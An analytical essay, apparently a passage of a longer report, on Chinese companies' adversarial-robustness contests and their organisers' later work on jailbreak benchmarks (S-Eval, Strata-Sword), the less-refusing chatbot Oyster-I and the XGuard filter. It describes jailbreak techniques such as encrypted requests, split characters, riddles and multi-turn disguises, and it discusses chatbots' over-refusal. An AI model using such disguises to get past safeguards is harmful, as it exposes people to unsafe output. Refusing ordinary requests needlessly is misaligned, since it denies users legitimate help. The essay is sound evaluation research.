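4. It strengthens the pull if more than one in five recent attempts succeeded, and weakens it if fewer did.

Dong and colleagues proved that without the pull, the number of attempts needed for one success grows with the square of the number of pixel values, and a 112-by-112-pixel photograph has 37,632 of them. In a space that large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction the program has to move.

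Against three published face recognisers, the team's average squared change after 5,000 queries was at least 30 times smaller than that of the next-best method. The team then tried ten pairs of photographs on the face-verification service that Tencent offered to outside developers, counting any similarity score above 90 as a match. With up to 10,000 queries per pair, the team's method needed a typical change of about 13 levels out of 255, compared with about 33 for the two other methods that worked.

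After the same number of queries, changes of only 1 to 2 levels fooled the published recognisers, so Tencent's service was considerably harder to fool. However, ten pairs is a small sample, and the researchers chose the threshold themselves. A service could also detect one customer submitting thousands of nearly identical faces. Dong and colleagues do not mention any change that Tencent made as a result.

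### Five companies compared

Alibaba's security department ran the contests, and its staff also wrote papers and released the EasyRobust library. The other companies organized their robustness work differently.

Tencent's robustness work was split between a research laboratory and its security teams. Three of Dong's co-authors worked at Tencent AI Lab, and the company supported his internship through its Rhino-Bird training programme. On the security side, Bo Shi of Tencent's Yunding Lab gave a talk in Las Vegas about using neural networks to disguise malware from anti-virus software, and Tencent was represented in GeekPwn's Shanghai round. There is no sign that the two sides worked together. The main public result was the paper with Dong. Unlike Baidu and Huawei, Tencent is not known to have released a general toolkit.

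Baidu's best-documented work on robustness was done at X-Lab, its security research group. *Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) describes a toolbox that generates adversarial examples for models built in six software frameworks, including Baidu's own PaddlePaddle. Baidu had first released the toolbox more than a year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu details its adversarial toolbox for testing robustness of AI models*. One part, Perceptron, measures the robustness of image classifiers, object detectors and commercial cloud services. The separate *Perceptron Robustness Benchmark*, apparently a version of the same tool, also has a public leaderboard. Its support for PaddlePaddle was still listed as in progress. Baidu later added a lighter toolkit for PaddlePaddle and programs for detecting and resisting attacks, all under the name *Advbox Family*. As of May 2026, the project's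 public code had not changed for more than three years.

Huawei offered robustness testing through MindArmour, a toolkit that accompanies MindSpore, its framework for building neural networks. One module generates and detects adversarial examples, strengthens models against them and measures the result. Another tests models with large numbers of altered inputs to find failures, and a third deals with private information in training data. A copy of the code includes an attack on a face recogniser that Huawei had trained, using a pattern designed for a face mask. In the published run, which covered only one face, the recogniser's confidence in the right person fell from about 27% to 2%. Its confidence in the chosen wrong person rose from 1% to 11%, making that person its top answer. There is no record of a test with a printed mask.

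Ant Group had an obvious reason to care about robustness, since customers of its payment service, Alipay, could pay by showing their faces. But no reliable source shows which Ant Group unit worked on robustness before 2023 or what it released.

| Company | Unit | Main public output | Known part played by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Security department | Contests, papers, EasyRobust | Contestants and at least one intern |
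| Tencent | AI Lab and security teams | Attack on its own face service | An intern did most of the work |
| Baidu | X-Lab, a security research group | AdvBox | An intern gave the Las Vegas demonstration |
| Huawei | MindSpore developers | MindArmour | None known |
| Ant Group | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The Baidu intern was Weilin Xu, a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, who showed how adversarial examples might deceive the cameras of self-driving cars. Baidu also had an earlier link to the contests through Jianyu Wang of Baidu Research USA, a co-author of Kurakin's who was very probably on Xie's team in 2017.

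### The Artificial Intelligence Security Competition of 2022

None of these five companies helped organise the 2022 contest. The contest's report, *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* by Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), lists the organisers as the Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, the national emergency response team for industrial control systems, Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and the start-up RealAI. The contest was part of a larger competition for new technology in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Yinpeng Dong, who attacked Tencent's face service, is the first of the report's 52 authors.

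An AI-written summary published by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, outlines the results. The leading deepfake teams trained on both labelled and unlabelled examples, and used their models to label some of the data. Teams in the driving track designed patches that fooled the object detectors YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN in videos from a driving simulator, and teams in the face track designed patches that fooled face recognisers. Turnout and scores are unconfirmed.

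The patches are the most interesting difference from Alibaba's 2020 object-detection round, where thin lines scored better than anything an attacker could print. The 2022 tasks were closer to attacks in the physical world, although the driving track ran in a simulator.

### The same few groups

Tsinghua appears in nearly every major contest, first as a competitor and later as an organiser.

| Contest | Tsinghua's part |
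|---|---|
| Google, 2017 | First in all three tracks |
| GeekPwn online, 2018 | Second in targeted attack and defence, third in non-targeted attack |
| GeekPwn live rounds, 2018 | First in Las Vegas, third in Shanghai |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Five co-authors of the report |
| Alibaba's sixth round, 2021 | Co-organiser, and joint second place in the unrestricted track |
| Alibaba's AAAI round, 2022 | Co-organiser |
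| Artificial Intelligence Security Competition, 2022 | Co-organiser |

Some of the same people were also involved in several contests. Dong and Pang were on the TSAIL team in both 2017 and 2018 and helped Alibaba in 2021. Dong was also one of five Tsinghua authors on Brendel, Brunner and colleagues (2020), the report on the Adversarial Vision Challenge. Jun Zhu, who supervised TSAIL's 2018 team, was on the list of advisers and judges that TechNode published before the GeekPwn contest. This was a nominal conflict of interest, although fixed scoring formulas would have left judges little influence over the online tracks. Xie, the nearest equivalent outside China, came second in Google's defence track, then won GeekPwn's defence track and its Shanghai round.

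The field was much larger than these few groups. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for robustness research by clustering papers that cite one another. They found three clusters totaling 6,154 papers, and the largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples. China and the United States both published rapidly growing numbers of papers between 2018 and 2020, but American papers clearly outnumbered Chinese ones. Chinese researchers had taken up robustness more enthusiastically than interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

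Later counts cover AI safety much more broadly. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a data project at Georgetown University, counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 12% had authors at Chinese organisations and 30% at American ones. Among the most-cited tenth, the shares were 18% and 44%. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, put the overall American share at 40% for 2017 to 2022, so the figures are rough. The counts omit papers published only in Chinese. ETO also ranks companies, but by all their safety research, so its rankings would not separate Alibaba's or Baidu's work on robustness from the rest.

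### Research programme or recruitment

The companies' record could mean that they had serious robustness programmes, or that they mainly wanted publicity and access to talented students.

Some of the work would make little sense as advertising. Baidu's engineers wrote attacks for frameworks that other companies controlled, which was useful to people testing models but of little interest to anyone else. A company that only wanted good publicity would have attacked a competitor's service rather than its own, but Tencent AI Lab staff co-wrote a paper showing that Tencent's face service could be fooled, and Alibaba staff did the same for GreenNet, Alibaba's text filter, in the TextShield paper.

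Students did much of the visible work, and the contests gave companies a ranked list of people to hire, as Alibaba's recruitment fast track showed. Much of the record of the GeekPwn contest comes from press releases. There is little sign that the research reached products. Baidu's text filter did worst of the four that Li and colleagues attacked in 2020, about two years after Baidu created AdvBox. However, AdvBox was mainly for image models, and a different team may have run the filter.

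The use of interns is weak evidence that the companies did not take robustness seriously. Xie was an intern at Facebook when he built the defence that won in 2018, and Facebook gave him 128 graphics processors for it. Doctoral students write a large share of the papers from industrial laboratories everywhere, including those known for serious research. The companies' silence about their defences does not prove much either, because publishing a description could help attackers.

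Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent probably each had a small group doing real research, and the companies also valued the recruits and the press coverage. Alibaba comes closest to having had a programme, because its security department had its own filters to protect and kept up the contests, papers and software for several years. Tencent's record fits an interest in recruiting and publicity better, since its best-documented result depended on one student's internship. Huawei is harder to place, because the toolkit it supplied with a framework helps customers test their models but is little evidence of whether Huawei tested its own.

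Staffing would help settle the question. Employing permanent robustness researchers and keeping them after the contests ended would favour the first reading, while hiring prize-winners to work on recommendations or advertising would favour the second. Internal rules would be better evidence, particularly whether a face recogniser or content filter had to pass an attack test before release, and whether the company ever delayed a product that failed.

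Companies seldom publish such things, but an outsider could have answered part of the question by repeating Li and colleagues' test of the four text filters each year with the same posts. The results would have shown whether any of the companies fixed the problem after the paper came out, and whether Alibaba, whose own staff had found it, fixed it faster than the others.

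## 2023 to 2026: the organisers' work on language-model security

In May 2024, a little over two years after the AAAI round, three of Alibaba's contest organisers helped publish *S-Eval*, a safety test for large language models. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) put thousands of harmful requests to 21 models and counted how often each gave an unsafe answer. They also disguised the requests to get past the models' training to refuse, an attack called a jailbreak.

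Three more works from the same circle followed. In September 2025, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks by difficulty in *Strata-Sword*, and *Oyster-I* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described a chatbot trained to be both safe and helpful. In January 2026, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) described a model that screens conversations with other models.

### Who moved to language models

The two reports on Alibaba's sixth round list 13 people before the contestants. Six of those 13 worked on at least one of the four later publications.

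| Organiser in 2021 | Affiliation in 2021 | Later publications |
|---|---|---|
| Hui Xue | Alibaba | All four |
| Yuefeng Chen | Alibaba | S-Eval, Oyster-I, YuFeng-XGuard |
| Xiaofeng Mao | Alibaba | S-Eval |
| Yinpeng Dong, Hang Su, Jun Zhu | Tsinghua | Oyster-I |
| Yuan He, Chao Li | Alibaba | None of the four |
| Tianyu Pang, Qi-An Fu, Xiao Yang | Tsinghua | None of the four |
| Wenzhao Xiang | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | None of the four |
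| Jiayu Tang | RealAI | None of the four |

Chen, Mao and Xue gave the same Alibaba e-mail addresses in S-Eval as in Dong and colleagues' report on the white-box track, so they appear to be the same people rather than different researchers with the same names, which are often shared in China.

Some contestants seem to have made the same move. Yichi Zhang and Chang Liu were on GoodAdv, the runner-up in the unrestricted track, and Oyster-I lists both names among its 30 authors. They are probably the same people, because a Yichi Zhang and a Chang Liu had also worked with Xiao Yang, another GoodAdv member, on a test of image-reading models. Xiaojun Jia and Xingxing Wei, who worked on both Oyster-I and Strata-Sword, are very probably the Jia and Wei who came second in the logo round.

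The list of 30 authors shows little about who did what, though Xue's place at the end suggests a supervisory role. Still, Alibaba and Tsinghua went on working together after the contests. Chen and Su also co-wrote a 2024 paper on jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, and Ranjie Duan, who led Oyster-I for Alibaba, contributed to a Tsinghua method for training safer models.

The later work also grew out of Alibaba's text filtering, which did not come from the image contests. Jinfeng Li, who co-wrote S-Eval at Alibaba, is very probably the Li who led the TextShield research on disguised Chinese text, and Alibaba worked with Zhejiang University on both. The experts who wrote S-Eval's first test questions had many years of experience reviewing content.

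### A test written and marked by language models

Yuan and colleagues wanted a test that they could renew without much human labour, so they used language models both to write the questions and to judge the answers:

1. They drew up a list of 102 risks in eight groups, including crime, data privacy and extremism.
2. They trained a copy of Qwen-14B-Chat, one of Alibaba's own models, to write risky questions. Training it meant deliberately undoing its safety training.
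3. The same copy rewrote each of 20,000 questions using ten known jailbreak methods, which brought the total to 220,000.
4. A second copy of the Qwen model, the critic, labelled each answer safe or unsafe and gave a score and a reason.

The second step was necessary because ordinary models are poor at writing risky questions. GPT-4 refused 80% of the requests for such questions about crime, and only 12.3% of the requests produced a usable one. The unmodified Qwen model never refused, but only 19.0% of the requests produced a usable question. After the special training, 82.8% did.

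The program then discarded questions that were too much alike. For two questions $p_i$ and $p_j$ about the same risk, it computed

$$S(p_i, p_j) = 0.2\,S_{\text{sem}}(p_i, p_j) + 0.8\,S_{\text{lev}}(p_i, p_j)$$

where $S_{\text{sem}}$ compares the meanings and $S_{\text{lev}}$ is a similarity based on edit distance. It treated two questions as duplicates if $S$ was above 0.55. Most of the weight is on wording, so the program could keep two questions with exactly the same meaning. If $S_{\text{sem}}$ is 1 and $S_{\text{lev}}$ is 0.4, the result is 0.52, which is below the limit. The 20,000 questions therefore probably cover much less ground than their number suggests.

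The program also discarded a question if several models answered it safely, with an average confidence of at least 0.95. Yuan and colleagues reported that every model scored lower on S-Eval than on four other tests, and took this as a sign that S-Eval was better. But leaving out easy questions lowers scores whatever a test's other merits. The spread of the scores is better evidence. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, most models gave safe answers at least 95% of the time, which makes them hard to tell apart. On S-Eval, scores in Chinese ranged from 46.7% for Yi-34B-Chat to 79.7% for Baidu's ErnieBot 4.0.

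People labelled 2,000 answers, half in Chinese and half in English, to check the critic. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe answers.

| Method of judging | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for stock phrases of refusal | 74.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 78.0% | 72.4% |
| LLaMA-Guard-2, a safety classifier from Meta | 76.2% | 69.3% |
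| The S-Eval critic | 92.2% | 88.2% |

The comparison favours the critic because Yuan's team trained it, but not the other methods, on the team's own definition of an unsafe answer. The critic is also a Qwen model, and all 2,000 answers came from a smaller Qwen model. However, the critic's results correlated closely with LLaMA-Guard-2's across 12 models, which suggests that the two would rank models similarly even where they disagree about individual answers.

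The test also showed that safety training was uneven across languages. Baichuan2-13B-Chat answered safely 77.4% of the time in English but only 33.9% in Korean. ChatGLM3-6B scored highest in Korean because it often gave irrelevant or repetitive answers, which were unlikely to be harmful.

### Ten attacks on every question

S-Eval tested jailbreaks with 1,000 questions in each language, disguising every question in ten ways. Yuan and colleagues reported the average success rate of the ten attacks. They also reported a stricter "adaptive" rate, in which a question counted as broken if any of the ten worked. AutoAttack applied the same rule to image classifiers. The table gives the English results for some of the models.

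| Model | Undisguised questions | Average of ten attacks | Best single attack | Any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 30.9% | 16.9% | 40.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.0% | 32.8% | 73.9% | 91.1% |
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 28.5% | 48.2% | 93.4% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 58.1% | 58.8% | 90.1% | 99.5% |
| Average of 17 models | 38.4% | 43.6% | 73.8% | 95.6% |

LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 30.9% of the undisguised questions but to an average of only 16.9% of the disguised ones, because some clumsy disguises made it more likely to refuse. The average is misleading because an attacker who can try all ten attacks gets an unsafe answer to three-quarters of the questions.

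AutoAttack's results can be checked against the images' correct labels, but the stricter figure depends on the critic's judgements, which are sometimes wrong. The critic's results on the hand-labelled answers imply that it wrongly flags at least 7.7% of safe answers in English. If those mistakes were independent, a model that answered all ten versions of every question safely would still appear to fail on about 55% of the questions. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because the critic found no unsafe answers when LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct faced one of the ten attacks, so it evidently seldom errs on plain refusals. Even so, a figure of 95.6% is only approximate.

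One attack, which encrypts the request, worked better on more capable models. It succeeded on 0.1% of questions against Qwen-14B-Chat and 15.2% against GPT-4o, presumably because a weaker model cannot decode the request. In the image contests, by contrast, larger target models were mostly harder to fool.

The contests' white-box track had excluded randomness, but chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. Yuan and colleagues found that more randomness made models less safe. However, they measured this only on questions that a model had answered safely without randomness, so the score started at 100% and could not rise. A fair test would have included questions the model had answered unsafely, since randomness might have turned some of those answers into refusals.

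According to Yuan and colleagues, an unnamed industrial partner was already using S-Eval to test models that served millions of people. The partner is probably Alibaba, where five of the 12 authors worked.

### Jailbreaks in three levels

Strata-Sword grades attacks by how much reasoning a model needs to recognise a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, translated them into Chinese and sorted 15 kinds of attack into three levels. At the first level, the request is plain. At the second, the attacker adds one layer of disguise, such as shuffled words or a fictional setting. At the third, the model must take several steps to recover the request, which may be hidden in computer code or spread over a conversation.

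Three of the hardest attacks work only in Chinese. They use characters split into their components, acrostic poems and the riddles traditionally hung on lanterns at festivals. Splitting characters is also one of the six tricks that TextShield's developers had collected from real posts. That filter had to recognise a banned word, whereas an attack on a chatbot succeeds only if the model understands the disguised request well enough to answer it without recognising that it should refuse.

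The researchers tested 23 models with access only to their answers. They used QwQ-32B, another of Alibaba's models, to judge whether each answer was safe. The table shows how often attacks succeeded at the first and third levels.

| Model | English, plain | English, complex | Chinese, plain | Chinese, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 4.0% | 41.0% | 3.0% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
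| Oyster-I, built on Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.0% | 48.5% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| o1-preview | 0.0% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |

Most 2025 models had learned to refuse plain harmful requests, so a test made only of such requests would have rated nearly all the models safe. The American model Llama was weaker in Chinese and the Chinese model Qwen was weaker in English, which suggests that each had more safety training in its main language.

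Some of the paper's broader conclusions are less well supported. Zhao and colleagues argue that larger models in the same family are safer. Vicuna and DeepSeek fit this pattern, but Llama-3.1-70B did slightly worse than the 8B version in English, and Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B. They also report that a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B was safer than its parent in English but less safe in Chinese, but they used the figures for Qwen3-14B by mistake. With the correct figures, the DeepSeek model was safer than its parent in both languages, with the success rate of attacks falling from 31.6% to 16.0% in English and from 26.1% to 24.0% in Chinese.

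The samples are also small. At the second level, 100 requests in each language cover six kinds of attack, or about 17 requests for each kind, so one more success raises the success rate for that kind by about six percentage points.

Strata-Sword's headline figure for each model averages the three levels with equal weight, which is less strict than S-Eval's scoring. A model that refuses every plain request can therefore get a good average even if complex attacks often succeed. Oyster-I's 7.5% in English, for example, is the average of 0%, 2% and 20.6%.

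### A chatbot that refuses less bluntly

Duan and colleagues built Oyster-I because they thought safety training had made chatbots refuse too readily. A parent who asks about an unproven remedy for a sick child may mean no harm, and a flat refusal may send the parent to a worse source. Oyster-I is supposed to acknowledge the parent's worry, explain the danger and suggest something safer.

They treat the conversation as a game in which the model moves first and the user responds, so the model should choose its answer by considering what the user is likely to do next as well as whether the answer itself is harmless. The model also judges the type of risk, its severity and the user's intention separately. During training, a procedure called linguistic backpropagation uses feedback to revise the model's written reasoning step by step until the answer is as helpful as the safety limits allow.

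Duan and colleagues tested Oyster-I on a set of risky but well-meant questions they had written, with invented user profiles. It scored 0.5627 on a measure combining safety, helpfulness and guidance, compared with 0.6075 for GPT-5. But it was safer than GPT-5 on the most dangerous questions, scoring 93.94% against 79.00%.

The team also reported a safety score of 92.54 for Oyster-I on Strata-Sword, close to the 95.84 of OpenAI's o1. Each score is 100 minus the model's average attack success rate in the two languages. The scores are not fully independent, because many of the same people worked on both Oyster-I and the test, and an Alibaba model was the judge. RealSafe, a Tsinghua model that Dong helped to build and that Alibaba had no reason to favour, scores 92.33 by the same calculation, almost the same as Oyster-I.

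### What carried over from the contests

| Feature of the contests | Use in the language-model work |
|---|---|
| Attackers cannot inspect the target | Kept, but the test questions are public |
| The worst result counts for each input | Kept in S-Eval, dropped in Strata-Sword |
| People mark the results | People check samples and a model marks the rest |
| A separate filter protects the main model | Kept in YuFeng-XGuard |
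| A budget limits the change to each pixel | No equivalent |
| The attack follows gradients away from a correct label | Absent from these tests |

The contests hid their target models so that teams could not tailor attacks to them. Safety testers need to hide the questions instead, because the model is being tested. Alibaba published both S-Eval and Strata-Sword, so a developer could train a model on the questions and get an excellent score without making it much safer. S-Eval's program can generate new questions, which is a reasonable solution if testers use it. Strata-Sword's requests are fixed, although the researchers plan later versions with new attacks.

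Human marking declined because of the work it required. Yuan and colleagues put more than 500,000 queries to their models. If five people had marked each answer, as five had marked each image for Chen and colleagues in 2021, they would have made more than 2.5 million judgements, and each new model would have required thousands more.

The criterion for a successful attack also changed. An altered photograph had to keep its meaning, but a jailbreak's disguised request hardly needs to resemble the original, as long as the answer gives the attacker what the original asked for. Yuan and colleagues therefore showed their critic the answer alongside the undisguised question, partly because the disguise might have confused the critic too. This method needs no pixel budget or other limit on the change, but its results depend on somebody's definition of harm, whereas an image classifier's labels did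 not.

Some attacks on language models still use gradients to choose a string of characters that, added to a request, makes a refusal less likely. Pang and Jia published an improved version of such an attack in 2024, so this skill did pass from the image contests to language models, though not through Alibaba's own tests. In these attacks, the attacker has no wrong label to aim at and has to choose words instead of adjusting pixels slightly, so PGD's small steps don't work without changes.

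### Chatbots that read images

Dong's group at Tsinghua reportedly used transfer attacks against image-reading chatbots in 2023. That work would be the clearest technical link to the contests, because such attacks alter pixels, as the contest entries did. The success rates are unconfirmed.

Chen, Xue, Duan and Wei, from the same circle of researchers, helped develop a different kind of attack on such models in 2025. It uses requests that a model can understand but its safety training may not recognise. The text version, which Strata-Sword includes, shuffles the words of a request.

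### Filters for chatbots

YuFeng-XGuard does roughly the same job for conversations with language models as GreenNet did for people's posts. It gives a structured assessment of the risk instead of a yes or no. According to a copy of its model card, *YuFeng XGuard Reason 8B*, a business can add or change categories of forbidden content by writing instructions for the model. This helps when definitions of abuse differ between companies, as they did among the four Chinese text filters tested in 2020.

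XGuard's developers have compared it with other filters on many test datasets. Its performance on the disguised Chinese that got past GreenNet is unconfirmed.

Alibaba also has a second family of filters, Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for safety guardrail risk detection* explains how customers can install and adapt the smallest version. There is no sign that the contest organisers built Qwen3Guard, so Alibaba may well have produced a modern filter without their help.

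### Contests since 2023

It is unconfirmed whether Tianchi has hosted any generative-model contest that continues the Security AI Challenger Program. AI security contests have continued elsewhere in China and now cover a wider range of subjects.

Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026) is a guide for entrants to the second national-style contest of this kind for university students, with a final on 22 August 2026. Each university could enter up to three teams. The teams edited programs for three tasks:

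- Poisoned data: the platform secretly corrupts a share of a training set, for example 10%, and the team's program has to find the corrupted items.
- Model inversion: an attacker queries a model and tries to reconstruct its training data, and the team has to make this harder.
- Watermarks: the platform makes a model leave a hidden mark in its output, and the team has to detect the mark.

None of the tasks involves adversarial examples. The contest is mostly about theft and tampering in industries such as finance, power and medicine. One of the guide's cases is a drone that mistakes a mark painted on a pylon for a landing pad. The guide also lists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a language model reads, among the current dangers, but no task covers it.

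The contest has the same weakness as Google's 2017 contest. The platform uses a default attack on the model, so a defence that stops it may fail against an attacker who knows the defence. One technique suggested to entrants is obscuring the model's gradients, which in image classification mostly made weak models look strong. The guide mentions no penalty for false alarms in the search for poisoned data. If the platform counts only the corrupted items found, a program that flagged everything would get full marks.

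### Would the work have happened anyway?

China issued interim measures on generative-AI services in 2023, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's guide cites them among the rules its contest platform follows. To satisfy a regulator, a company with a chatbot needs a list of forbidden content, a large supply of test questions and a filter. S-Eval and YuFeng-XGuard provide all three, so Alibaba would have had good reason to pay for them even if it had never run a contest.

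Several details support this explanation. Yuan and colleagues based their list of risks on governments' safety policies and companies' content rules. XGuard's model card describes its categories as adapted for regulatory use. An outside review, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), describes S-Eval as well suited to checking compliance. Alibaba also signed the Chinese AI industry's safety commitments, alongside Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, according to the entry *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Alibaba's *Model Governance* lists safety evaluation as a phase in the development of its models, though this is weaker evidence than a release delayed by a failed safety test would be.

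Regulation does not fully explain this work. S-Eval's sources include a US government framework, and half of its questions are in English. Oyster-I is meant to refuse less often, an odd priority for a company worried mainly about forbidden output. By 2023, researchers in countries without such rules were also writing jailbreaks and tests for them, including AdvBench, the source of Strata-Sword's requests. Once chatbots became popular, specialists in attacking models would probably have turned to them even without regulation.

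The rules and the rise of chatbots explain the subject and timing of this work, but not the choice of partners. The contests may have influenced that choice, since they had already brought Alibaba's staff together with Dong, Su and Zhu, and probably with Zhang, Liu, Jia and Wei. Chen, Mao and Xue already worked on security at Alibaba, so they might have tested chatbots even if they had never organised a contest.

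Baidu ran no contest series like Alibaba's, yet its chatbot, ErnieBot 4.0, answered S-Eval's questions more safely than Qwen-72B-Chat, Alibaba's largest model in the test, by 79.7% to 73.1% in Chinese and 87.6% to 71.5% in English. Yuan and colleagues thought ErnieBot led because of a filter around the model, which Qwen-72B-Chat lacked. The comparison is rough, and testing both companies' complete services would be fairer to Alibaba, but the result still makes it hard to argue that a company needed the contests to build a well-guarded chatbot.
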